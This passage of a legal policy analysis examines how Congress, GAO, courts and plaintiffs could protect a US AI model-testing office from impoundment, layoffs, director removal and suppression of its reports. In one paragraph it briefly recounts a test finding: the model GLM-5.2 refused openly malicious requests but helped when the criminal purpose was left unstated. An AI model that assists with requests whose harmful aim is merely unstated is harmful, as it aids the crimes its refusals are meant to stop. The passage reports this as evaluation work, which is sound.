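A year later Trump used the tactic on domestic spending. On September 25, 2026, five days before the fiscal year ended, he proposed to cancel $810 million from 11 accounts. About $567 million of that was for refugees and other new arrivals, according to the law firm Steptoe's newsletter, *The Topline* (2026). The rest included housing counseling, education for migrant students and help for minority-owned businesses. The House had already announced it would be out of session until November, so Congress had almost no chance to vote on the request.

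In a September 29 letter to congressional leaders, *Impoundment Control Act of 1974* (2026), GAO repeated that the president couldn't withhold the money past its expiry "regardless of size." So the rule would cover an office as small as the Center.

The next evening, Democratic senators Patty Murray and Jeff Merkley asked the Senate to approve a bill that would undo the request and ban new ones within 90 days of a funding deadline. They needed unanimous consent, and Republican Ron Johnson objected. Several of his fellow Republicans had criticized the tactic, including Susan Collins, who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee. *Congress Should Put an End to Pocket Rescissions* (2026), from the libertarian Cato Institute, calls the targeted programs wasteful but blames Congress for never closing a loophole it has known about for decades.

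Late on September 30, Judge Jia Cobb temporarily suspended the expiry of nearly $56 million in housing counseling grants, Hood-Nuño (2026) reported for Reuters in *US Judge blocks housing grant cuts while anti-DEI challenge proceeds*. She said she could not yet rule on the groups' wider request but didn't want them to lose the money permanently in the meantime. The Supreme Court had given the foreign aid groups no such protection, though the domestic grants raised no comparable question of foreign affairs.

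In October GAO found that the White House had illegally withheld more than $1 billion for education and health care research. By December GAO had found that Trump's budget office had violated the act 12 times, according to a Federal News Network count reported in *Trump's Pick to Lead Government Spending Watchdog Won't Say Whether His Administration* (International Business Times UK, 2026). The White House has ignored such findings, arguing that an agency of the legislature can't bind it.

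GAO's leadership may soon change. Its acting head has been wary of suing the administration, and Trump has nominated Eric Ueland, one of Vought's deputies at the budget office, as comptroller general for a 15-year term. A Senate committee advanced him 8 to 7 on December 1. Ueland told senators that he would resist interference. He also said he had avoided reading GAO's findings against the administration so as not to prejudge them, and he declined to say whether the administration had broken the law. If the full Senate confirms him, he will decide how hard GAO pursues the budget office over money it withheld while he served there.

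### Ten million dollars on September 30

The Center has some protection from a pocket rescission because the money in NIST's research account doesn't expire, though Congress could set an expiration date in any year's appropriation. Two hypothetical cases show the effect, both set in September 2027, when the Center has $10 million it hasn't committed.

In the first case, Congress has made the money available for fiscal 2027 only. On September 25 the president asks Congress to cancel it, and the budget office freezes it. GAO objects, Congress doesn't vote, and after September 30 the Center can't commit any of the $10 million. If it had signed a $6 million contract for cloud servers on September 24, it would keep that $6 million and lose $4 million. The Center would also lose the uncommitted money if the president made no request and NIST failed to use it in time, whether because of slow recruitment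 or an unlawful order.

In the second case, the money has no expiry date. The president makes the same request on the same day, and the Center still has $10 million on October 1. The administration may withhold the money until about November 9, or somewhat later if Congress adjourns for a long time. The administration must then release all of it and can't make the same request again. A president who refused to release it would be breaking the law, but the money would stay in the account, and a court or a later administration could release it.

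Delay would still hurt the Center, because after waiting a year for money it would be testing models their developers had already replaced. A large unspent balance would also give appropriators a reason to provide less the next year, or to cancel the balance themselves. Expiring money gives an agency a reason to hurry, but money that lasts is safer for an office that has trouble hiring.

Even unlawful withholding would be hard to prove, because the law does not set out the Center's share as a separate sum, and NIST could easily carry $10 million into the next year for innocent reasons. GAO would need something like the Ukraine footnotes to link the unspent money to a decision about the Center. If Congress named the Center and its sum in the appropriations act, auditors could at least see whether NIST had spent it.

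Neither the GAO findings described here nor the 2026 reporting on the Center documents an impoundment of the Center's money. One could still have occurred, since a small delay inside NIST's account might never become public. NIST's spending plan for fiscal 2026 was late, but a late plan isn't in itself an impoundment.

An administration could also have another agency use the money. In September 2026 Democrats on the House Appropriations Committee accused the Pentagon of signing an agreement that could give it access to billions of dollars meant for NIH research. Under a similar agreement, NIST could perhaps pay a security agency to test models, and GAO would then find no unspent money.

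## Who can ask a court to make the agency act

GAO's findings don't bind the executive, so anyone who wants to force an agency to obey a statute has to go to court. They need standing, which means showing that the agency's failure harmed them in particular and that a court order would help. The statute must also require something specific enough for a judge to order. A suit to make the Center test models could fail on either point.

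### Members of Congress

Members of Congress who write a law usually can't sue an agency for ignoring it. In 1996 Congress let the president cancel individual spending items, and six members who had voted against the law challenged it. The Supreme Court dismissed their suit in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997), although the law expressly allowed members to sue. The justices reasoned that any loss of power fell on Congress as a whole, not on the six personally. They also noted that neither chamber had authorized the suit. A year later, in *Clinton v. City of New York*, the Court allowed New York City and a group of Idaho potato growers to sue because they had lost financial benefits under the same law, and it struck the law down.

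Courts have not settled whether a whole chamber of Congress can sue. In 2015 a federal district judge let the House sue the Obama administration for paying health insurers without an appropriation, but dismissed its claim that the administration had delayed another part of the same health care law. A suit over an agency's failure to test models would look more like the delay claim. In 2020 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court that hears many cases against agencies, ruled that the House could sue over unappropriated money for President Trump's border wall. The Supreme Court vacated that ruling in 2021, after President Biden had halted construction, so it is not binding precedent.

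Congress has better prospects when it sues for information. In 2020 the full D.C. Circuit held that a House committee had standing to enforce a subpoena against Don McGahn, Trump's former White House counsel. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, so a committee could subpoena the Center's unpublished evaluations and ask a court to enforce the subpoena. The committee might have to wait a long time, since McGahn testified about two years after his subpoena, under a settlement.

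A 1928 law may also help individual members. It lets any seven members of the House oversight committee demand information from an agency on matters the committee covers. The D.C. Circuit ruled in 2020 that members had standing to sue when an agency refused such a demand. The Supreme Court agreed to review the case but vacated the ruling in 2023 after the members dropped their suit. Seven members could still demand the Center's reports under this law, but it is uncertain whether a court would back them.

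### The comptroller general

Under the Impoundment Control Act, the comptroller general can ask the federal district court in Washington to order officials to release money they are unlawfully withholding. The comptroller general must first send Congress an explanation and wait 25 days. Only one comptroller general has filed such a suit, in 1975 over housing money, and the Ford administration released the money before the court ruled.

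The waiting period makes the comptroller general's power to sue nearly useless against a late pocket rescission. Trump made his September 2026 request five days before the money expired. Even if the comptroller general had notified Congress the same day, he couldn't have sued before late October.

The comptroller general's power to sue is also open to constitutional challenge, and no court has settled the question. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court placed the comptroller general in the legislative branch and held that he can't execute the laws. Ten years earlier, it had written that the Constitution entrusts lawsuits over breaches of the law to the president, not Congress. The comptroller general could answer that the order to spend would come from a judge.

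He can sue only over withheld money. If NIST spent the Center's whole budget on facial recognition, he could not sue, because no money would have been withheld.

### Researchers, companies and the public

Outsiders can sometimes sue when an agency denies them information. In *FEC v. Akins* (1998), voters wanted the American Israel Public Affairs Committee, a lobbying group, to disclose its donors and political spending. The Federal Election Commission had decided that the disclosure law didn't apply to the lobbying group. The Supreme Court held that the voters had standing because they said a statute entitled them to information that would have helped them judge candidates.

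The Court narrowed this idea in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021). A credit bureau had flagged thousands of people as possible matches for names on a government list that includes terrorists, and told them about it in the wrong format. The justices ruled that people who couldn't show harm from the format had no standing to sue over it. So a plaintiff who is missing a document must also show what difference that made. But the Court distinguished laws that require disclosure to the public, so *Akins* still stands.

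Plaintiffs have since won a case of this kind against the White House budget office. In March 2025 the office took down the website where it must post its apportionments. The watchdog groups CREW and Protect Democracy Project sued, and in July a district judge ordered the office to put the data back. The D.C. Circuit refused to pause the order, and the office restored the site in August. An AI researcher who relied on the Center's evaluations could make a similar claim if a law required the Center to publish them. Under H.R. 9363, the Center's annual report would go only to two committees, so a researcher would have no right to it.

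A lost opportunity can also count as harm. In *Global Health Council v. Trump* (2025), the D.C. Circuit found that aid groups had standing to challenge a freeze on foreign aid because they had lost the chance to compete for the money, even though they might not have won any. By the same logic, a developer that wanted the Center to test its model could have standing if the Center never set up the process the bill requires for voluntary agreements.

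Ordinary users of AI have a weaker case. Someone who feared a cyberattack would have to show that a test by the Center would probably prevent it. The Center can't stop a release, so a court would probably find the link between testing and preventing an attack too speculative.

### A duty that a court can enforce

Most suits against federal agencies rely on the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which lets courts compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed." The Supreme Court read this power narrowly in *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004). A statute required the Bureau of Land Management to keep certain areas suitable for preservation as wilderness, and the alliance sued, alleging that the bureau was letting off-road vehicles damage them. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel only a discrete action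 that the law requires and that the statute let the bureau choose how to protect the land.

The Court contrasted this with a law that gave the Federal Communications Commission six months to write certain rules. A judge could have ordered the commission to issue the rules promptly but couldn't have dictated their content. The justices worried that judges would otherwise be supervising an agency's daily work.

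*Heckler v. Chaney* (1985) gives agencies even more freedom when they decide whether to enforce a law against someone else. Death row prisoners had asked the Food and Drug Administration to act against the use of drugs for lethal injection, a purpose the agency had never approved, and it refused. The Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review such a refusal, because an agency must decide where its limited staff will do the most good. Congress can limit that freedom by specifying when the agency must act.

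Even when a law requires a discrete act, courts may let an agency delay it. Since 1984 the D.C. Circuit has weighed several factors, including any timetable Congress set, whether the delay endangers people's health and what other work the agency would have to postpone. A plaintiff doesn't have to prove bad faith, but an agency with few staff and many duties has a reasonable defense.

### The order to review Yucca Mountain

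The closest precedent for a successful suit is the D.C. Circuit's *In re Aiken County* (2013), in which the court ordered an unwilling agency to resume technical work. The Nuclear Waste Policy Act provided that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission "shall consider" an application to store nuclear waste at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, and required it to approve or reject the application within three years, with a possible fourth. The Department of Energy applied in June 2008, but the Obama administration then turned against the site. According to Judge Raymond Randolph's concurring opinion, the commission's chairman, Gregory Jaczko, told staff in October 2010 to end their review and remove key findings from their reports.

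The plaintiffs included South Carolina and Washington, two states that were storing nuclear waste with nowhere permanent to send it. Three Washington residents also sued. One of them, Robert Ferguson, writes in *Court Finally Rules on Yucca Mountain's NRC License Review* (2013) that the other plaintiffs included a national association of utility regulators and Nye County, Nevada. The plaintiffs asked for a writ of mandamus, a court order that makes an official perform a clear legal duty.

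The court moved slowly. In 2011 it indicated that it would probably grant the writ if the commission missed its deadline. In August 2012, after the deadline had passed, it waited another year so that Congress could change the law. Congress did not change it, and on August 13, 2013, the court voted two to one to order the commission to resume the review.

The commission still had at least $11.1 million for the work. It argued that this wasn't enough to finish, and that Congress had shown it wanted the project to stop by recently giving it little or nothing. Judge Brett Kavanaugh, now a Supreme Court justice, replied that Congress often pays for long projects in stages. He wrote that Congress speaks through the laws it passes, and no law had told the commission to stop. If there is money to carry out a statutory duty, a president can't ignore that duty because he disagrees with the policy.

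Chief Judge Merrick Garland dissented because he thought the order was pointless. The commission had asked for $99.1 million in the last year it expected the project to go ahead. It still had to resolve 288 disputed claims, and the parties had named more than 100 expert witnesses for the first phase alone. The commission had since reassigned its staff, dismantled its computer system and put its documents in storage. Garland predicted it would spend its remaining money "unpacking its boxes" and packing them up again.

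He also pointed out that the court had tolerated much longer delays. It had once refused to issue an order when an agency was eight years past a statutory deadline, and in two other cases it had refused after three years and acted only after six. The majority answered that five of his eight examples involved no fixed statutory deadline, and that in the other three the court had made clear it would step in if the agency still didn't act. A suit over the Center would fail if a court tolerated a delay of six or eight years, because H.R. 9363 would expire after five.

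The full court declined to rehear the case that October, according to a Harvard Law Review comment, *In re Aiken County*. The commission then had its staff finish their safety evaluation, which they published in full by January 2015. They found that the design met most safety requirements but that the Energy Department hadn't secured the necessary land and water rights. The commission added a groundwater study in 2016. But Congress never paid for the rest of the proceeding, and a decade after the ruling the commission still hadn't approved or rejected the application. Garland was right that $11 million wouldn't pay for a decision, but it did let the staff finish and publish a safety evaluation that officials had tried to suppress.

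The Center's yearly budget is about the same as the sum in the Yucca Mountain case, but testing a model costs far less than licensing a nuclear waste site, so an order to test would be harder to dismiss as useless. The plaintiffs in that case, however, had waste in their own states, a fixed deadline and a single application for the commission to decide, and H.R. 9363 offers nothing as definite for American models.

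### Suits over withheld money

A plaintiff with standing also needs a cause of action, a legal rule that lets them bring that kind of claim. The foreign aid groups lost in August 2025 because they didn't have one. They had argued that President Trump violated the Constitution by withholding money Congress had appropriated. The D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 that they were really alleging violations of statutes, and that a plaintiff can't turn a statutory violation into a constitutional claim.

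The groups couldn't sue under the Impoundment Control Act either. The court reasoned that Congress had given the comptroller general the right to sue after giving notice and waiting, and wouldn't have let everyone else skip those steps. It suggested that private parties might be able to join a suit he had started.

Two weeks later the same judges reissued their opinion with a footnote that left open whether private groups could use the Administrative Procedure Act to enforce the appropriations act itself. When the case returned to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), the judge relied on that footnote and ordered the administration to commit the money.

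In September 2025 the Supreme Court blocked a lower court's order that the government spend $4 billion in foreign aid, partly because the majority thought that the Impoundment Control Act probably ruled out this kind of suit and that mandamus was probably unavailable. These views were preliminary, but the Court had said two months earlier that its interim orders should guide lower courts in similar cases, so its decision matters beyond foreign aid.

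Justice Elena Kagan's dissent relied on the act's first section, which says that nothing in the act affects "the claims or defenses of any party to litigation concerning any impoundment." The government answered that this covered only lawsuits already pending in 1974. An early House draft did limit the clause to older disputes, and then-Solicitor General Robert Bork suggested that Congress had dropped the limit by accident. Kagan's reading is closer to the enacted text. She also noted that only a month earlier, the government had told the appeals court that private groups could sue to enforce appropriations.

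If the majority's preliminary view becomes final, the comptroller general may be the only person who can sue when the executive simply refuses to spend. *The Crisis of Appropriations Law* (2026), an article in the Washington University Law Review, describes appropriations law as often exempt from judicial review. *The DC Circuit's Tangled Impoundment* (2025), a post on a legal blog, predicts that the appeals court's opinion will give later courts little guidance.

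A suit over the Center would therefore have a better chance if it asked for model evaluations rather than money. The appeals court distinguished the Yucca Mountain case because that case concerned a required licensing process and involved appropriated funds only indirectly. A claim that the Center must evaluate models would fit that description, unlike a claim that NIST must spend $10 million on the Center. No court has yet decided whether this distinction holds under the Supreme Court's order.

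Later rulings are mixed. In August 2026 the full D.C. Circuit ruled on $20 billion in clean energy grants that the Environmental Protection Agency had canceled. Six of the ten judges thought the agency had probably broken the law by ending the grants over a policy disagreement (Los Angeles Times, *Divided federal appeals court says Trump administration was wrong*, 2026). The judges split evenly on the order protecting the grants, so it stayed in force (The Spokesman-Review, *Trump's EPA was wrong to terminate billions in climate grants*, 2026). An earlier panel had sent the grant recipients to the Court of Federal Claims, which can award money but can't keep a program running.

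Even so, the court kept the groups' money frozen through November 9 to allow an appeal, according to *$20 Billion In Suspicious Biden-Era Climate Grants Remains Frozen* (2026), from the conservative outlet American Greatness. The groups also had signed grants and money in a bank account, whereas no one could make a comparable claim to the Center's unspent budget.

An administration can also end a suit by withdrawing the decision it challenges. The D.C. Circuit threw out an order against the White House budget office's broad freeze on grants and loans because the office had rescinded the memo behind the freeze, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Voids Block On OMB Funding Freeze*.

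### Decisions that nobody writes down

The reported June 2026 order to stop publishing the Center's assessments raises a different problem, because no written version has surfaced. A similar question has arisen in litigation over the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created by statute. Russell Vought, the White House budget director, took over the bureau in February 2025, closed its headquarters and told staff to stop working. Judge Amy Berman Jackson found that the bureau's leaders had decided to shut it down, and she blocked mass firings.

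In August 2025 a panel of the D.C. Circuit (2025) voted two to one to reverse her. It held that employees had to take their claims through the separate system for civil service disputes, and that the other plaintiffs, who used the bureau's services, hadn't identified a "final agency action," which is what the Administrative Procedure Act lets courts review. The employees' union replied that this would let agencies escape review by never announcing their decisions, according to the ABA Banking Journal (2026).

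Bloomberg Government's *Full DC Circuit Will Review Trump's Bid to Dismantle CFPB* reports that the full court agreed to hear the case and vacated the panel's decision. Current and former members of Congress took part only as outside supporters, filing a brief through the Constitutional Accountability Center. In June 2026 the court sent part of the dispute back to Judge Jackson without deciding how far the executive can shrink an agency that Congress created, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *D.C. Circuit Sends CFPB Restructuring Dispute Back to District Court* (2026).

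Leaders of the CFPB say they can perform its legal duties with 200 people, down from 1,755, according to American Banker's *Appeals court sides with CFPB's union, blocks job cuts*. A commerce secretary could likewise say that a Center with five testers can perform its legal duties, and H.R. 9363 sets no minimum staffing level that would refute the claim.

### Four duties from H.R. 9363

The table assumes that Congress enacts the text the House Science Committee approved and that the secretary of commerce then does as little as possible.

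| Duty | Likeliest plaintiff | What a court could order | What it could not order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish the Center | A developer that wants a testing agreement | Creation of the office by a set date | A particular budget or number of staff |
| Appoint a director | Possibly the same developer | An appointment by a set date | The choice of a particular person |
| Evaluate American models | A developer that has asked for a test | Publication of the missing definition, then perhaps some testing | Which models to test, or how thoroughly |
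| Publish the results | Nobody, since publication is optional | Nothing under the bill | A public report |

Establishing the Center is the easiest duty to enforce, because it is a single act with a 60-day deadline. The main difficulty would be finding someone willing to sue. A developer with standing would need the government's goodwill for its next release, as OpenAI did when officials delayed GPT-5.6 in the summer of 2026. If the secretary renamed the existing office and then cut it back, the plaintiff would face the question left unresolved in the consumer bureau case.

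The duty to appoint a director is just as definite, but standing is harder to show. People who challenge a vacancy or an acting official usually do so because that official has fined or regulated them. The Center can do neither, so a developer would have to argue that the vacancy had delayed its testing agreement, and the secretary could respond by having an acting director sign one.

A suit over testing should probably begin with the definition of a covered system. NIST must publish the definition within 180 days, so publishing it is a discrete act with a deadline. The definition is also information for the public, so a researcher who needed it might have standing under *Akins*. A court could order NIST to publish a definition but couldn't stop it from writing a narrow one.

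A complaint that the Center tests too few American models would be weaker. It would resemble the one about off-road vehicles in Utah, since the bill sets no number or schedule for tests. If the Center had tested none for two years, a judge might find that it had withheld action the law requires, though a single test could end the case. The Center would still need a company's consent to test unreleased models, and a court couldn't force the company to give it.

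The government might also cite *Heckler* and argue that the Center must be free to decide how to use its few testers. In a part of his Yucca Mountain opinion that no other judge joined, Kavanaugh wrote that an agency's freedom not to prosecute private parties doesn't let it ignore duties that a law places on the agency itself. That reasoning seems to apply to the Center, which prosecutes nobody, but it would only show that the Center must do some testing.

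The bill does not require publication of results, so a plaintiff has no duty to enforce. Anyone can still request the results under the Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refuses. The bill exempts information that companies supply, but that exemption might not cover the Center's own tests of a publicly available model. The government could still classify the results or claim that they were part of its internal deliberations. The case over the budget office's website suggests that a court would enforce a duty to publish if Congress changed "may" to "shall" and added a deadline.

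None of these suits would let a judge require the agency to do good work. In 1988 the D.C. Circuit declined to decide whether a report on offshore oil leasing was thorough enough, because Congress had asked for the report and could judge it. In 2002 another appeals court dismissed the tobacco industry's challenge to a federal report that classified secondhand smoke as a cause of cancer, because the report had no direct legal effect for the court to review. The Center's evaluations would have no direct legal effect either.

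Suppose a court ordered the Center to evaluate OpenAI's newest model. The Center could send the model 30 openly malicious requests, record that it refused most of them and file a two-page report. That test would miss the kind of weakness the Center found in GLM-5.2, which refused most openly malicious requests but helped when the request didn't state its criminal purpose. An experienced tester would know to try both kinds of request, but a judge who had ordered only "an evaluation" would have no legal basis for rejecting a report that covered only the first.

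## Who controls the director, the staff and the findings

A judge who can't tell a thorough evaluation from a token one has to rely on the people who carried it out. The executive hires those people, picks their director and decides what they may publish. So even if the Center has a statute, a full budget and a duty to test models, the public could still learn nothing from it. In the summer of 2026, the Center kept its money and went on testing, but officials reportedly told it to stop publishing.

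### Appointing a director

The commerce secretary appoints the Center's director, and H.R. 9363 would leave that unchanged. The Senate doesn't vote on the choice, and no law limits how long an acting director can serve.

Under the Federal Vacancies Reform Act of 1998, an acting official in a post that requires Senate confirmation can normally serve for 210 days after the post falls vacant, plus any time the Senate spends considering a nominee. After that, only the head of the agency may perform the duties that the law reserves for that post.

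The act might have made little difference in 2026. Chris Fall resigned in July, three months after taking over, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became the Center's acting director, according to Khanna (2026), a letter from Rep. Ro Khanna to the commerce secretary. If the 210-day limit had applied, Raman could have stayed until about mid-February 2027.

Congress could bring the post under the act by requiring Senate confirmation. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) points out that Congress may require confirmation even for lower-ranking officers, and that the requirement could influence whom a president chooses. But the director would then be a presidential nominee, and the post could stay empty for months while the Senate and the White House argued. Applying the three-month deadline in H.R. 9363 to every vacancy,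 instead of only the first, would be simpler.

### Firing a director

In March 2025 President Trump fired Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces antitrust and consumer protection law. A 1914 statute let a president remove commissioners only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office." Trump accused them of none of these and told them their service didn't fit his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the district court. She relied on *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), in which the Supreme Court had upheld the same statute after President Roosevelt fired a commissioner.

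On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter*. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to fire at will anyone who uses it on his behalf. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts treated all of this as executive power. On the same day, the Court let Federal Reserve governors keep their protection from being fired at will because of the central bank's distinct history.

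The Court overruled *Humphrey's* except for the idea that an agency with "no part of the executive power" may fall outside the president's power to remove its leaders. Roberts cited an earlier case that had distinguished enforcement from powers "of an investigative and informative nature," which can simply help Congress do its job. Testing a model and reporting the score seems very similar to those investigative powers. But Justice Clarence Thomas did not join this part of the opinion, so it had only five votes, and it did not decide the status of any particular office.

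Roberts wrote that Congress may create independent agencies to help with its own functions but may not "foist those agencies upon the President." The Center would be an awkward fit for the kind Congress may create, because it belongs to the Commerce Department and signs agreements with companies for the government, and H.R. 9363 would give it a place in White House policy talks. An evaluator that worked for Congress would be easier to defend legally.

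The director's low rank may offer better protection. The director answers to the head of NIST and the secretary, and so would probably be an "inferior officer," the American legal term for an official who works under another appointed official. In *United States v. Perkins* (1886), the Supreme Court let Congress limit the dismissal of inferior officers appointed by a department head. In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), it upheld similar protection for a special prosecutor. *Slaughter* overruled neither case, and the Congressional Research Service considers the question open. Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in her dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to inferior officers and even civil servants, and noted that the government's lawyer hadn't denied it.

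Congress could provide that only the secretary may dismiss the director, and only for misconduct or neglect. A president could still fire a secretary who refused to dismiss the director, but the next secretary would also need a lawful reason. Supporters of the Center would risk little by including this restriction, because when the Supreme Court strikes down a removal clause, it usually leaves the rest of the statute in force.

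A weaker rule would let the executive fire the director but make it tell Congress why. A president must already give Congress 30 days' notice and detailed reasons before removing an inspector general, who audits an agency from within. Trump fired about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without doing so. In September 2025, a federal judge found that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

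### Whether a president should have this control

Roberts argued that voters need to know whom to blame when the government uses its power badly, and that they can't vote out a commissioner. He also argued that insulating an agency from the president doesn't remove politics from it, because this tends to give Congress more influence. On this point he quoted a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now one of the three dissenters. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed with the ruling, used William Humphrey himself as an example. Humphrey was supposed to be a neutral expert, but he was a former congressman who got his FTC seat largely through party loyalty and had close ties to a lumber industry the commission had investigated.

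Sotomayor replied that people and companies plan on the assumption that expertise and law, not only political favor, will guide some government decisions. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists made a similar argument about the Center. In the Associated Press story carried by ABC News, she said she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in offices with this much influence.

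The argument about blame is strongest for an agency that can fine a company or ban a product. The Center can do neither, so voters would lose little if the president couldn't fire its director at will. But its findings are worth much less if readers suspect that a developer's standing with the White House affected them. Collin Burns's removal, which some officials linked to the administration's feud with Anthropic, gave them reason to.

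Still, protecting the director can't make him and the president trust each other. Roberts quoted President Grant, who asked what faith an executive could put in "officials forced upon him." A president who couldn't fire the Center's director could stop inviting him to meetings. Even while Fall had his job, the White House decided what to do about Anthropic's models largely without the Center.

### Keeping the testers

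An executive can shrink an office it can't abolish. H.R. 9363 would give the Center a basis in statute, which CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, has had since 2018. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Ask GAO to Examine CISA Staffing Cuts* reports that CISA's workforce fell from about 3,300 in January 2025 to 2,389 that December, a drop of 28 percent. By the following summer, its parent department wanted to recruit about 600 people, while the president's budget proposed cutting nearly 900 more positions.

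The formal way to lay off federal employees is a reduction in force. The agency must follow set rules on whom it lays off first and normally has to give each person 60 days' written notice. Recent hires still on probation have much less protection, and a young office like the Center has many recent hires.

The appropriations committees also expect notice before layoffs. The House committee's notice rule, which covers money moved within an account, applies to staff cuts of 5 percent or more, which would be one person in an office of 20 testers. The notice gives the committees time to object, but they can't veto the layoffs.

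A ban on spending money on layoffs protects staff more strongly. In November 2025, Congress barred agencies from using any money to carry out reductions in force through January 30, 2026, as part of the law that ended a long government shutdown. A federal judge enforced the ban against several agencies that December. Appropriators could write a permanent version for the Center, but it would not stop testers from resigning.

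Resignations are probably the larger risk. Ordinary federal salaries are capped at around $200,000, and AI companies pay senior researchers several times that. Special pay authority can narrow the gap, but someone in the executive branch has to use it. Under the government-wide law on pay for critical positions, an agency needs approval from the federal personnel office, which first consults the White House budget office. H.R. 9363 would let the secretary approve higher pay directly, which would remove those two possible vetoes but leave the secretary's.

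Transformer describes the Center as small but as having some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led alignment research at OpenAI. An office like this could lose much of its ability to test models if three or four people left. Michael Kratsios told the House science committee in July 2026 that the government should recruit such people for "tours of duty," according to FedScoop. That is realistic, but many testers will then expect their next job to be at a company whose models they are testing. They also have an unusual kind of independence, because someone who can triple her salary by leaving doesn't have to sign a report she disagrees with.

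Changes in working conditions can push people out too. In a February letter, House Science Committee Democrats (2026) asked NIST's acting head about a rumored policy on foreign researchers. They said it would severely damage the agency's ability to work with world-class talent. Committee staff had been asking about the policy for weeks and had received no answer.

### Who gets to see the results

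H.R. 9363 leaves publication to a director whom the secretary can fire. The national security agencies are also gaining influence over testing. Analysts interviewed for a Wall Street Journal story in the Hindustan Times doubted that the Center could keep sharing its findings with the public and other researchers if those agencies took control.

Congress could make publication compulsory, as it did for the Pentagon's weapons testing office. That requirement did not keep the office's reports public. In 2026, Military Times reported that the Pentagon had put them behind a login. A better clause would set a deadline and require publication on a website that anyone can open without an account. It would also list what each report must contain, such as the model's name, the version tested and the score on every benchmark, so that a department could not meet the deadline with a short, vague report.

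A third method is to send each report to Congress and the department at the same time. The weapons testing office has also long had this duty, so the defense committees should have received its annual report even after the public lost access to the collection. The defense secretary may add comments, but the law doesn't give him a chance to edit the report first. Congress went further with the National Taxpayer Advocate, an Internal Revenue Service official who handles taxpayers' complaints. Her annual reports go straight to the tax committees, and the law forbids the Treasury and the White House budget office from reviewing them beforehand. She has no power over tax policy, and her office has sent such reports for more than two decades.

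The executive branch objects to rules like this on constitutional grounds. The Justice Department argued in 1982 that Congress can't require an agency to report directly to it, because the president is entitled to supervise what his subordinates tell Congress. Presidents of both parties have since signed laws with such requirements but declared that they would treat the requirements as requests. No court has settled the matter. The reasoning in *Slaughter* helps the executive because it treats officials as the president's assistants. Congress can answer that it needs accurate information to write laws and that a test score isn't a policy recommendation.

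In 2003, Medicare's chief actuary, Richard Foster, estimated that a proposed drug benefit would cost well over $500 billion in ten years, while members of Congress were working with a figure of about $400 billion. His superior, Thomas Scully, threatened to fire him if he shared his estimates with them, and the bill passed. Appropriations acts forbid paying the salary of an official who stops an employee from communicating with Congress, and GAO concluded in 2004 that the department couldn't lawfully have paid Scully's. The department rejected that conclusion, and the Justice Department had already advised that applying the ban to a case like this would be unconstitutional. The same ban covers the Center's staff today, though it is uncertain how much it protects them.

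Secrecy is a fair concern for some findings. The usual answer is to publish the conclusions and put the explanation of how an attack works in a classified annex. The July 2026 assessment of Kimi K3 publicly reported how far the model got into a simulated network, which suggests that a public version can still be useful. But the executive decides what to classify, so it could move everything of interest into the annex. Members of Congress could read the annex but couldn't discuss it in public, and few science committee staff have the clearance to help them. A list of items that must be public would limit this, though a determined president would probably claim that his authority over secrets overrides it.

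Promises to companies complicate all of these methods. Developers lend the Center unreleased models on the understanding that it will keep their information confidential. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses such information without legal authority can go to prison for up to a year and must be fired. A statute that ordered publication would supply that authority. But testing is voluntary, and a company that expected an embarrassing report might stop sending its models. Reports to Congress avoid some of this problem, because the Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't let agencies withhold information from Congress, but companies would still worry about leaks.

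A developer can also publish the findings itself. Transformer notes that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by Britain's institute and none found by the Center. It isn't clear whether the Center found none or the companies left its findings out. Future agreements could require developers to publish a summary written by the Center, perhaps after 90 days to fix any vulnerabilities.

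### Letters

The first known request from Congress to resume publication came from a Republican, Sen. Ted Budd of North Carolina. He wrote to Kratsios and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, on June 30, 2026 (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Budd (2026) made a commercial case as much as a safety one, arguing that the Center's research helps American companies that build models and benchmarks. The Center published its assessment of GLM-5.2 two and a half weeks later. The letter may have helped, but no public evidence connects the two.

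On August 3, five Democratic senators wrote to ask how the administration restricts access to models. They addressed the letter (Office of Senator Warner, 2026) to six officials, including the secretary of state and the White House chief of staff. None of the six runs the Center, which fits the accounts of who was making the decisions.

In a letter of August 13, Khanna asked Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick directly about the missing reports. Khanna is the senior Democrat on the House's select committee on China (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation’s (CAISI) Lack*, 2026). He asked Lutnick to justify the departures of Burns and Fall, the deletion of the testing agreements from the department's website and the block on model assessments. The letter is inconsistent about Fall's departure, describing it in one place as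 a resignation and in another as an ouster by the White House.

Khanna based much of his case on the administration's own AI Action Plan, which told the Center to study Chinese models for censorship and party propaganda and to publish the results "as appropriate." He wrote that the Center's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered these topics. The plan's wording gives the administration an easy defense, as does the optional clause in H.R. 9363.

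Khanna asked Lutnick to reply by September 1, and no reply has become public. Lutnick had no legal duty to send one. The Justice Department has held since 2017 that only a chamber of Congress, or a committee or chair acting for it, can formally conduct oversight, so agencies may treat letters from other members as ordinary correspondence. Khanna's letter fell into that category because he was in the minority party and chaired no committee or subcommittee.

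### Subpoenas and other pressure

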